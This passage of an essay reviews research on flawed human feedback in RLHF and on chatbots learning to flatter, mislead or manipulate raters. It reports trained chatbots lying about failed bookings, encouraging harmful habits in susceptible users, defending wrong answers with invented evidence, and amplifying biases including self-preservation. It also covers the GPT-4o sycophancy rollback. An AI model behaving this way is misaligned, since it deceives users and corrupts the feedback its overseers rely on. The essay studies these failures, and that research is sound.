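Accuracy hardly moved until the labels were close to random, but the reward margin halved when 16.3 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for a larger one. As the example shows, random reversals pull the recorded share towards 50 percent, which shrinks the gap between the two replies' scores. The gap halves when about 23 percent of labels are reversed, but A still scores higher until half are reversed, and accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher.

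Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect bad labels. Wu could reliably detect even 10 percent corruption by comparing several trained models with models trained on clean labels, but a developer rarely has a set of labels known to be clean. A smaller margin between scores matters little if the developer uses only the order of replies, but it matters more if training weighs the reward against something else, such as a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

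To test the practical effect, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. A damaged reward model picked the reply it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded that reply. The benefit over choosing at random shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and it disappeared at 50 percent. The damaged models' top scores still rose when there were more replies to choose from, but this is not evidence of quality, because adding candidates can never lower the top score under any scoring method. Wu did not train a chatbot with the damaged reward models.

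Wu reversed the 30 percent of comparisons with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wording probably also affects close calls most, since a change that moves a 50 percent preference to 62 percent moves a 90 percent preference only to 94 percent. But wording would change only some of those answers, so reversing all of them is a much harsher test.

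These results are a good answer to the sceptic about carelessness, but they are weaker evidence about framing, which can change which reply people rate higher. To test the effect of framing, researchers need to vary how they ask people for ratings and then examine what the reward model learns.

### Changing only the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with a simple driving game. Participants learned how a delivery van earns and loses points on a grid, watched pairs of short routes and said which they preferred. The researchers then fitted a reward function to the answers and checked whether a van trained on it would drive well under the real scoring.

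People can judge a van's short route by the points the van collects, or by how good its decisions are given where it could still go. These standards can conflict, because a van that stops for coins may end up far from its destination. Reward-learning methods have to assume that people use one of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge by the assumed standard, and compared each attempt with a control group.

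| Intervention | People per group | Answers moved towards the intended standard | Reward function learned from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant figures for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both standards | Better for both |
| Train people to use one standard | 10 | Yes, for both | Better for decisions, worse for points |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Only for points | Better for both |
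| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly, and significantly only for points | Better for both |

The control group for the last intervention answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers chose these wordings by voting among themselves. They describe the wording's effect on people's answers as relatively small, and it was much weaker than the effect of training people or showing them the figures.

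They repeated the question experiment in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. There they separated decision quality from a third standard, how much a route actually improved the van's prospects. Neither new question moved answers significantly towards its intended standard. The question meant to draw attention to prospects instead moved answers significantly towards decision quality. A developer who rewords an instruction may likewise change the data in unforeseen ways.

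These experiments show that elicitation can be improved, since with most of the interventions the same number of answers more often produced a van that drove well. They also show that whoever designs the elicitation can steer the answers. People trained to judge by points so far followed that rule closely, yet they rated how often they agreed with it at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained to judge by decision quality gave their own rule an average of 6.3. Answers from the points-so-far group produced a worse reward function than the control group's, which the researchers attribute to a technical difficulty in learning from that kind of judgement.

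In the driving game, the researchers could tell whether they had improved people's answers or only swayed them, because they had fixed the scoring in advance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods don't change a person's underlying reward function, only how the person uses it to answer. That claim is reasonable when people have just learned the scoring rules, but it is harder to defend for chatbot replies, where people may form their preferences while answering and there is no true score to check against. If a company changed the question from "Which reply is better?" to "Which reply would keep you talking?", it might get more consistent answers but train a worse assistant.

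The results may not carry over directly to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to help mainly with long sequences of decisions. Most chatbot training instead treats a reply as a single step, in which case the standards they compared largely coincide.

### Which remedies have been tested

Ghafouri and colleagues propose building consistency checks into annotation. Developers would repeat some items, reword others, reverse the order of replies, and compare a person's answers to different items involving the same value. The researchers suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, preferably in another session. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. A thorough programme would retest a fifth or more of the items after a week or two and interview some annotators about how they understood the task. That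 would raise costs by at least half.

Developers could then drop unreliable answers, give them less weight or rewrite the items that caused trouble. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on cleaned data, and they call how such cleaning would affect reward models an open question. Wu trained reward models on damaged labels but did not test a repair, and recommends asking annotators how confident they are, checking their choices against each other, and having them state their criteria before they choose. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people directly about features such as length and comparing the answers with their later choices.

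Of these four studies, only the one by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how changing the way feedback was elicited affected a learned reward function, and it used a game and groups as small as nine. Repeated items, reworded items and order checks would be much easier to add to ordinary annotation, but none of the four studies measured how they affect the trained model.

The checks also differ in how much they leave the developer to decide. A developer who finds an order effect can show each order to half of the annotators and average the results. If a repeated item gets scores of 10 and 100, the developer has a reason to ignore both. But when two reasonable wordings produce different majorities, the developer still has to decide which wording to use.

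## Whether trained systems learn to influence the people who rate them

Annotation studies usually vary the question they ask raters and keep the replies fixed. In training, the replies change too, because each round makes highly rated kinds of reply more common. If people give high ratings to flattery or confident mistakes, a system can learn to produce them. The most familiar result is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

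Discussions of this problem often conflate four effects. A system may get a higher rating for a reply that is no better, change what someone believes, change what someone wants in a way that outlasts the conversation, or identify susceptible people and treat them differently from everyone else.

Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan. The user might enjoy the praise and click thumbs-up without believing it. If he does believe it, he may still want honest criticism just as much. If months of praise make him stop wanting criticism, his preferences have changed. If the chatbot praises weak plans only for users who seem to crave approval, it is targeting those users. A better rating for a worse reply is enough to spoil the training data, but the dispute over which of Alice's preferences to trust is about lasting changes in what people want.

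### Training on simulated users

Chatbot companies have good reasons to train on ratings from ordinary users as well as from paid annotators. User ratings cost nothing to collect, and users who like a chatbot come back to it. To see where this could lead, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

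Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. After each batch of conversations, they trained it to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, then collected a new batch.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
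| Travel and other bookings | Not hearing about a failed booking | Report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although the method only sampled replies at random and reinforced the ones users liked. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. Real people seeking help with a harmful habit would often prefer a hard truth.

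They therefore ran the therapy setting again with only a small share of susceptible users. Even when just 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and behave well with the rest. It told them apart by background details, such as signs that someone depended heavily on the chatbot. It still targeted them when the details did not describe anyone as gullible.

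Training can favour harmful behaviour towards susceptible users even when they are a small share of all users. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of honest ones. A chatbot that is honest with everyone earns approval 98 percent of the time, and one that is harmful to everyone earns it 2 percent of the time. A chatbot that is harmful only to susceptible users earns approval every time, so training favours it. A developer watching average approval would see it rise by only two percentage points compared with honesty towards everyone.

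Paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. It can only learn what works on annotators in general. Users reveal a good deal about themselves during a conversation, and some chatbots also keep information from earlier ones.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with disappointing results. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75 percent of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also had another language model remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, it could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline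 conversations the filter let through.

The trained chatbots often showed few problems on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, their scores matched the original model's. The safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training to find it.

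Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the chatbot over as many as 10 steps, since longer horizons might encourage more manipulation. Harmful behaviour did not clearly increase compared with one or two steps. But training was unstable, and they suspect their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon, so the result is poor evidence that long horizons are safe.

In another test, a trained chatbot wrote out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often justified misleading the user as being for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot was deliberately steering the user or training had selected both the behaviour and the excuse for it.

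These experiments show two of the four effects, winning better ratings and picking out susceptible people. They cannot show a change in anyone's beliefs or lasting preferences, because they used only simulated people.

### Real evaluators and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. They then tested the models on people. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

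| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model based on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model based on judgements of such answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

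Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests people wrote for them. The students spent slightly longer on the new programs and still made more mistakes.

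Wen and colleagues therefore show both higher ratings and changed beliefs about whether a particular answer was right. Nothing suggests that the evaluators came to want anything different. They wanted correct answers throughout, and had a financial reason to.

Wen and colleagues presented this as the unintended result of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and dispute that description. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against them. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time, regardless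 of the question.

They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full stories and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training instead of stagnating. This suggests that a model may gain more by being correct than by being persuasive when it can find the right answer and the reward model can check it.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text. But the choice of model or prompt must have mattered too, because when they cut the text again and kept the newer model and prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, the cuts were milder, affecting roughly a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised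 if the cuts explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that training software commonly cuts long texts. They add that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real annotators rarely have time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable for some annotation work, but the model answering the questions also lacked the text it needed, and a developer would normally fix that. The human results are still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained with a reward model that cannot check the facts. They provide little evidence about how often standard RLHF produces such a model.

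Carroll, who worked on the critique, also co-led the study with simulated users. The critique disputes the claim that Wen and colleagues observed an incentive to mislead at work in a realistic setting, but it does not dispute that training on feedback creates this incentive.

### Slants that come with good replies

A system can also gain from ratings without misleading anyone. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out that a comparison records which reply someone preferred but not why. The model being trained usually writes both replies. If its better replies also tend to promote a certain brand, annotators will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to favour the brand as well.

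This is another form of the problem of the unidentified frame term. Suppose a reply's score is the sum of a value for quality and a value for the slant. If every good reply has the slant and no poor reply does, the comparisons determine only the sum of the two values. To separate them, developers need good replies without the slant or poor replies with it. If the model never writes such replies, developers have to get them from another source.

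For their main experiment, Hahm and colleagues chose a harmless slant, frequent use of the word "AI". They trained a small model so that, when a request contained "can you", about half its replies were helpful and used "AI", while the rest were poor and mostly left it out. Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked four replies to each of 5,120 requests, and the researchers trained on the best and worst of each four.

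In 41 percent of these pairs, only the better reply contained the keyword, while in 0.1 percent only the worse one did. When GPT-4.1 compared replies with similar content, it ranked the version without "AI" higher 79 percent of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings nevertheless scored the version with "AI" higher in 77 percent of similar pairs. Two common training methods then raised the share of replies containing the keyword from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent.

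To check whether people would rank the replies the same way, Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the best and worst of four replies to each of 50 requests. Of the 1,000 answers, 993 were usable. In 36 percent of these, the best reply had the keyword and the worst did not, and in 1.3 percent the reverse was true. The survey supports the first step of the mechanism, but the model was not trained on these answers.

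The effect depended on the link between the keyword and quality. When Hahm and colleagues made replies with and without the keyword about equally good, the keyword did not become more common, even when a reward model chose the best of 16 replies. A slight difference in quality restored the effect, raising the keyword's share from 11 to 33 percent. The method also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, praise for particular brands and self-preservation.

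Better reward models did not easily solve the problem. Four reward models from other developers penalized the keyword but still ranked replies containing it higher, because those replies were better. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model slowed the keyword's spread by the fifth round, but the replies also improved less.

The researchers built the link between slant and quality into the model, so alignment tampering in these experiments is not, despite its name, a tactic that the model discovered. They leave open whether such links arise in normal training. The study demonstrates only the first of the four effects, and an unusual form of it. The annotators were right about which replies were better, and their beliefs and preferences stayed the same, but the way the comparisons represented those beliefs and preferences changed.

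### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

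OpenAI had trained the update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' ratings can sometimes favour more agreeable replies. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

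User approval influenced both the training of the sycophantic model and OpenAI's decision to release it. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

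This case is the closest one here to a complete loop outside the laboratory, because real users' ratings helped train a model that other real users then responded well to. But OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI does not report measuring whether users' beliefs or preferences changed. The public evidence shows only that users rated the model better in an initial trial, and the problem became clear within days of the full release.

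OpenAI said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent, but it would not distinguish a user the chatbot had served well from one it had made easier to satisfy. Objectives that add up satisfaction over time have the same limitation.

### How users rated conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another research group, searched for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, hand their moral judgements over to the chatbot, or act against their own values. A language model classified the conversations so that researchers did not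 have to read private messages.

Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment potential, because a conversation rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

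The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, people had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretting it. They found no case in that week's data of someone adopting a moral judgement that was not their own. They warn that such a change could easily go unnoticed, since it would appear in the data only if the person recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

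The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Conversations in the rated sample | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for harm, all three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a moral judgement not their own | Lower |
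| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Lower |

People seem to dislike the result when they notice a problem. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually does not notice, so the rating stays high. Developers can therefore use a thumbs-down to find a message that a user regrets sending, but they are less likely to find a mistake that the user now believes.

The ratings do not show that risky replies caused the higher scores. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may be generous raters. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the data included only people who chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose during the year, but they could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving ratings had changed.

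They then tested whether a reward model would encourage such replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit them, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose the best. The share of chosen replies that were harmful changed little as the number of candidates grew. Raw user ratings would probably have increased that share. This fits OpenAI's account, in which another reward signal had restrained sycophancy until user ratings gained more influence. However, a neutral reward model does not remove the problem.

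The study provides evidence about ratings and, in a small share of conversations, about beliefs. It followed conversations rather than people, so it could not detect lasting changes in what anyone wanted.

### Experiments on people

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) first found that 11 AI systems endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

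People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In these experiments, sycophancy caused both the changed beliefs and the higher ratings. People may have been less willing to repair the relationship because their preferences had begun to change, or simply because they believed the other person was at fault.

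*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that ratings can depend on what people know about a reply. In the study, 179 people used a chatbot with no advertisements, labelled ones or unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble noticing the unlabelled advertisements and rated those replies higher. When they learned about the advertisements, they considered them manipulative and intrusive. Training on the first judgement would increase hidden advertising, while training on the second would reduce it. The second judgement deserves more weight because people had learned a relevant fact by then, unlike in the disease problem, where both wordings give the same facts.

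Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied decisions instead of ratings in *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants faced financial or emotional problems and discussed the options with an assistant. Some assistants were neutral, while others had hidden instructions to promote a harmful option. People who talked to the manipulative assistants moved towards harmful options much more often. Assistants given a set of established psychological strategies were no more effective than those given only the hidden goal.

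This comes closer to a change in preference, because people's views of the options shifted during the conversation. But the options were hypothetical and the shift may not have lasted. People may also have kept the same goals but come to believe that a different option would serve them better.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that the systems influenced people's actions as well as their survey answers. But the donations do not show that people came to care about a cause they had previously thought unimportant, since a good argument can also remind people of what they already value.

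The last two studies were designed to test influence, so their results concern whether AI systems can influence people, not whether training on ratings makes them do so. A system that can persuade people still needs an incentive to persuade its raters.

### What has not been tested together

Most of the training experiments used simulated raters, and most of the experiments on people did not train a system on their answers. The next table shows whether each study used human raters and whether it trained a system on the answers.

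| Study | Source of the ratings or rewards used in training | Real people in the study | Effects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | None | Better ratings, picking out susceptible users |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models fitted to human judgements, or simple program tests | 45 evaluators | Better ratings, changed beliefs |
| Hahm and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 20 annotators, whose answers did not train the model | Better ratings |
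| OpenAI | Real users, among other sources | Users of ChatGPT | Better ratings in a trial |
| Sharma and colleagues | No training experiment | Users of Claude | Higher ratings for risky conversations, some changed beliefs |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | 2,405 participants | Better ratings, changed beliefs |
| Tang and colleagues | None | 179 participants | Better ratings |
| Sabour and colleagues | None | 233 participants | Changed choices |
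| Hackenburg and colleagues | None | People whom AI systems or skilled persuaders tried to win over | Changed views and donations |

There is some evidence for each of three steps: people rate sycophantic replies highly, training reinforces whatever people rate highly, and conversations with AI systems can change beliefs and choices. The GPT-4o update suggests that the first two can combine in a commercial product. It is less certain that all three do, because simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and companies use other rewards that can limit the behaviour. The dispute over the study by Wen and colleagues is another reason for caution, since a plausible argument can fail on a technical detail, such as whether the model could read the story.

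Evidence that a system picks out susceptible people comes only from simulations, and none of these studies measured a lasting change in preferences. Because the studies could not detect such changes, they provide little evidence about whether the changes occur. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Williams and colleagues had no real users, and note that repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's ratings in such sensitive settings would be costly and might be unethical.

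Researchers could begin with something less sensitive, such as how much detail people like in a summary. They could train one chatbot for several rounds on ratings from its own users, give a similar group a chatbot that never changes, and compare what both groups want some weeks after they stop using the chatbots. Someone other than the chatbot would have to ask about their preferences, using several wordings, so that a temporary effect of the question isn't mistaken for a new preference. If the first group came to prefer the kind of summary that was easiest to produce, the researchers would also need to check whether its members had learned something about summaries or had only gotten used to that kind.

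## Whether manipulation can be told apart from acceptable influence

If an experiment found that a chatbot had changed what its users wanted, researchers would still have to decide whether it had taught them something or manipulated them. If designers can tell the two apart, they can reward a system for teaching and advising people and penalise it for manipulating them. If they can't, they must either accept all influence, including the kind that made Bob a conspiracy theorist, or try to prevent all of it, which would rule out tutors and therapy chatbots. The first two views also depend on this distinction, because anyone who recovers or constructs a person's preferences has to know which of that person's answers the system produced.

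The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Much ordinary influence fits neither description. For example, a graphic warning about smoking can influence people without hiding anything from them or giving them a new argument.

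### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of values

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann calls this the value change problem. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect how those values change. A system can therefore go wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one. Reward lock-in, for example, prevents legitimate change by holding people to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown.

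Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good. A person's standards change along with their values, so it is unclear whether to judge the change by the old standards or the new ones. In one of her examples, a man finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so any difference in legitimacy must lie in the process. Ammann suggests asking how much the person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

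Suppose a music teacher has a pupil who likes only pop songs. The teacher plays string quartets for her, explains how they work and assigns an hour of listening a week. After a year, the pupil loves quartets. Another girl watches one clip of a quartet on a video app. The app plays a second clip automatically and sends her a reminder every evening. After a year, she listens daily and feels uneasy when she misses a day.

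Most people would trust the teacher more than the app, but Ammann's criteria do not clearly favour the teacher. The pupil's parents chose the lessons and she has to do the homework, whereas the other girl installed the app herself and can delete it. To favour the teacher, we have to look at more than whether each girl is formally free to leave. The pupil can ask why a piece is good and disagree with the answer, while the app gives the other girl no reasons to consider and makes continuing easier than stopping. Ammann discusses a similar case, in which a recommender system gets someone hooked on jazz videos, and finds it only partly legitimate. She offers self-determination as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education.

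Self-determination is also hard to apply when the values are new. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a paradox. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was, and if they don't, the change is not her own doing. Callard answers that values can depend on a goal, so the values someone is trying to acquire can guide her before she fully has them. This fits a pupil who senses that quartets have something to offer, but not one who sensed nothing until the lessons had changed her. The second pupil may be just as grateful for the lessons later.

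### Four criteria that can come apart

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, the 2023 paper that distinguished incentive from intent, Carroll and colleagues also consider covertness and harm.

| Criterion | A system meets it if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person raises its reward in training | A system may not act on an incentive, and may manipulate someone by chance without one |
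| Intent | We can understand it as planning how the change serves an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how it is trying to change them | It is unclear how much they would need to know about the system |
| Harm | The person would have been better off had it not acted | Someone has to choose a baseline and decide which changes are bad |

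A policy of registering people as organ donors unless they object meets some of these criteria but not others. It greatly increases registrations because people tend to stay with the default. Its designers intend this effect, and many people who are registered may not notice how the default affects them. But most people would call the result beneficial. Some would still say that bypassing a person's deliberation is itself a harm.

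An AI maths tutor that orders exercises to improve a pupil's results has an incentive to change what she believes, and it may plan how to do so. If she asked for help with maths, this influence is neither hidden nor harmful. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would count the tutor as manipulative. Dropping intent from the definition creates a different problem, because a system that tried a harmful, covert message once at random during training could then count as manipulative, even if it never did so again.

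The 2023 paper uses covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it can backfire. Suppose someone tells you about real, recent plane crashes to keep you from flying. You might see what they are doing and still be too frightened to fly. The covertness criterion would class this as coercion, because you know about the influence and do not assent to it, even though you still have all your options.

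### A conversation as powerful as brainwashing

Armstrong describes a pleasant ten-minute conversation that works as well as brainwashing, which is a problem for any test that judges influence by its process. The person agrees to talk, can leave at any time and need not hear any lies, yet ends up willing to obey any order. Armstrong concludes that we cannot rely on people's choices, their stated preferences or their preferences about their preferences. People approve of short conversations, but their approval depends partly on what such conversations normally do, and he thinks it will be hard to work out how much.

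One reply is that such a conversation would work whatever the merits of its conclusion. If the system could have convinced the same person of the opposite in the same ten minutes, its skill explains the result better than its reasons do. Researchers could check this by having the system try to persuade similar people of opposite conclusions.

The check works well for questions of fact, where good reasons should favour one side, but less well for underdetermined values. The American in 1948 who heard about fairness and spies could have ended up on either side, depending on which she heard first. A system that can argue her into either position may have manipulated her, or she may have had no settled view for it to override.

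### One model that fits two stories

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues that introduced Bob gives a more formal reason to doubt that manipulation can be told apart from acceptable influence. Diana, the tired woman with an AI trainer, does not want nudges to exercise while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants them even when she is tired. The paper gives her the same ratings as Bob.

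| Bob | Diana | Rating if the system leaves the person alone | Rating if the system influences the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Tired | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | Energised | −100 | +100 |

The system's actions also have the same effects in both stories, so any rule that uses only the states, actions, effects and ratings must treat Bob and Diana alike. Over a long enough horizon, adding up ratings as they occur favours influencing both, while ParetoUD, which lets every possible self veto a change, leaves both alone. No such rule can recommend nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone, even if that is the right policy.

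Some people would say the trainer should leave Diana alone too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic, and if it is, her story no longer conflicts with Bob's. Others would object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true or whether Diana hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that designers could record every morally relevant fact, and they expect real systems could learn very similar ratings for cases that people judge differently.

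The result shows that we cannot identify legitimate influence from the model's formal structure alone. It does not show that Bob's and Diana's cases are morally the same. Ammann's account would predict the result, because she thinks legitimacy depends on how a change happens, and the model does not describe this in enough detail. Carroll and colleagues suggest a richer model in which people can also rate a change from one state of mind to another. On a calm morning, Diana might approve of being pushed out of her tiredness, while Bob in his natural state would reject becoming a conspiracy theorist.

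### Testing the process

A system could disclose what it is trying to change and how. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation, and uses shifts in people's beliefs to judge whether it helps. Disclosure suits cases like the unlabelled chatbot advertisements in the study by Tang and colleagues. But designers often don't know how a trained model influences people, so they may have nothing accurate to disclose. In the reporters survey, the order of the questions affected respondents' answers even though they heard both questions in full.

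Disclosure is also less effective once a system has shaped how people feel about it. A girl who has come to see the video app as a friend might read "we send reminders so that you watch more" as a sign that it cares about her.

Another test is to ask people for their approval. The 2023 paper suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, then ask afterwards whether they approve of any change. It also notes that a company has a conflict of interest if users want to spend less time on its service.

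Later approval is weak evidence on its own that influence was acceptable, because the conspiracy theorist Bob approves and so would anyone brainwashed by Armstrong's conversation. Regret is more informative. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted a chatbot's message, some of whom wrote things like "it wasn't me". But people can feel this regret only if enough of their earlier judgement survives.

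Sharma and colleagues look for a standard deeper than momentary approval. They count a value judgement as distorted if it is not authentic to the person's values, meaning the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations. In their example, a person deciding whether to support clearing a forest comes under unconscious pressure from an AI assistant to put economic needs above the environment. The standard works if she has a settled commitment to the environment, but if she has never decided how to weigh the two, there is no authentic judgement for the assistant to distort.

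Approval beforehand is stronger evidence, but the system may have shaped that too. Suppose the girl starts by watching the app for 10 minutes a day, and the app adds 10 minutes at a time until she watches for three hours. She agrees before each of the 17 increases and is content after each one, so every step passes Pettigrew's test of approval before and after. At the start, though, she would have refused three hours. Comparing the result with what she first wanted would catch this, but it would also count against the teacher if the pupil would at first have refused an hour of quartets.

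Testing for reversibility, or whether people can go back to how they were, can also give the wrong answer. A single step would completely undo Bob's change, but he doesn't want to reverse it. The pupil's change is harder to undo, since she cannot easily stop hearing what her teacher taught her to notice. A better test would have people stop using a system for a few weeks, then ask whether they want to go back to it. This should reveal wants that last only while the system keeps prompting them, but it could miss a conspiracy theory that people still believe after the break.

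All of these tests are more reliable if someone other than the system records what people want before they have used it much. That is feasible for a new app but would be much harder for an assistant that someone has consulted every day since childhood.

### A legal definition and a developer's evaluation

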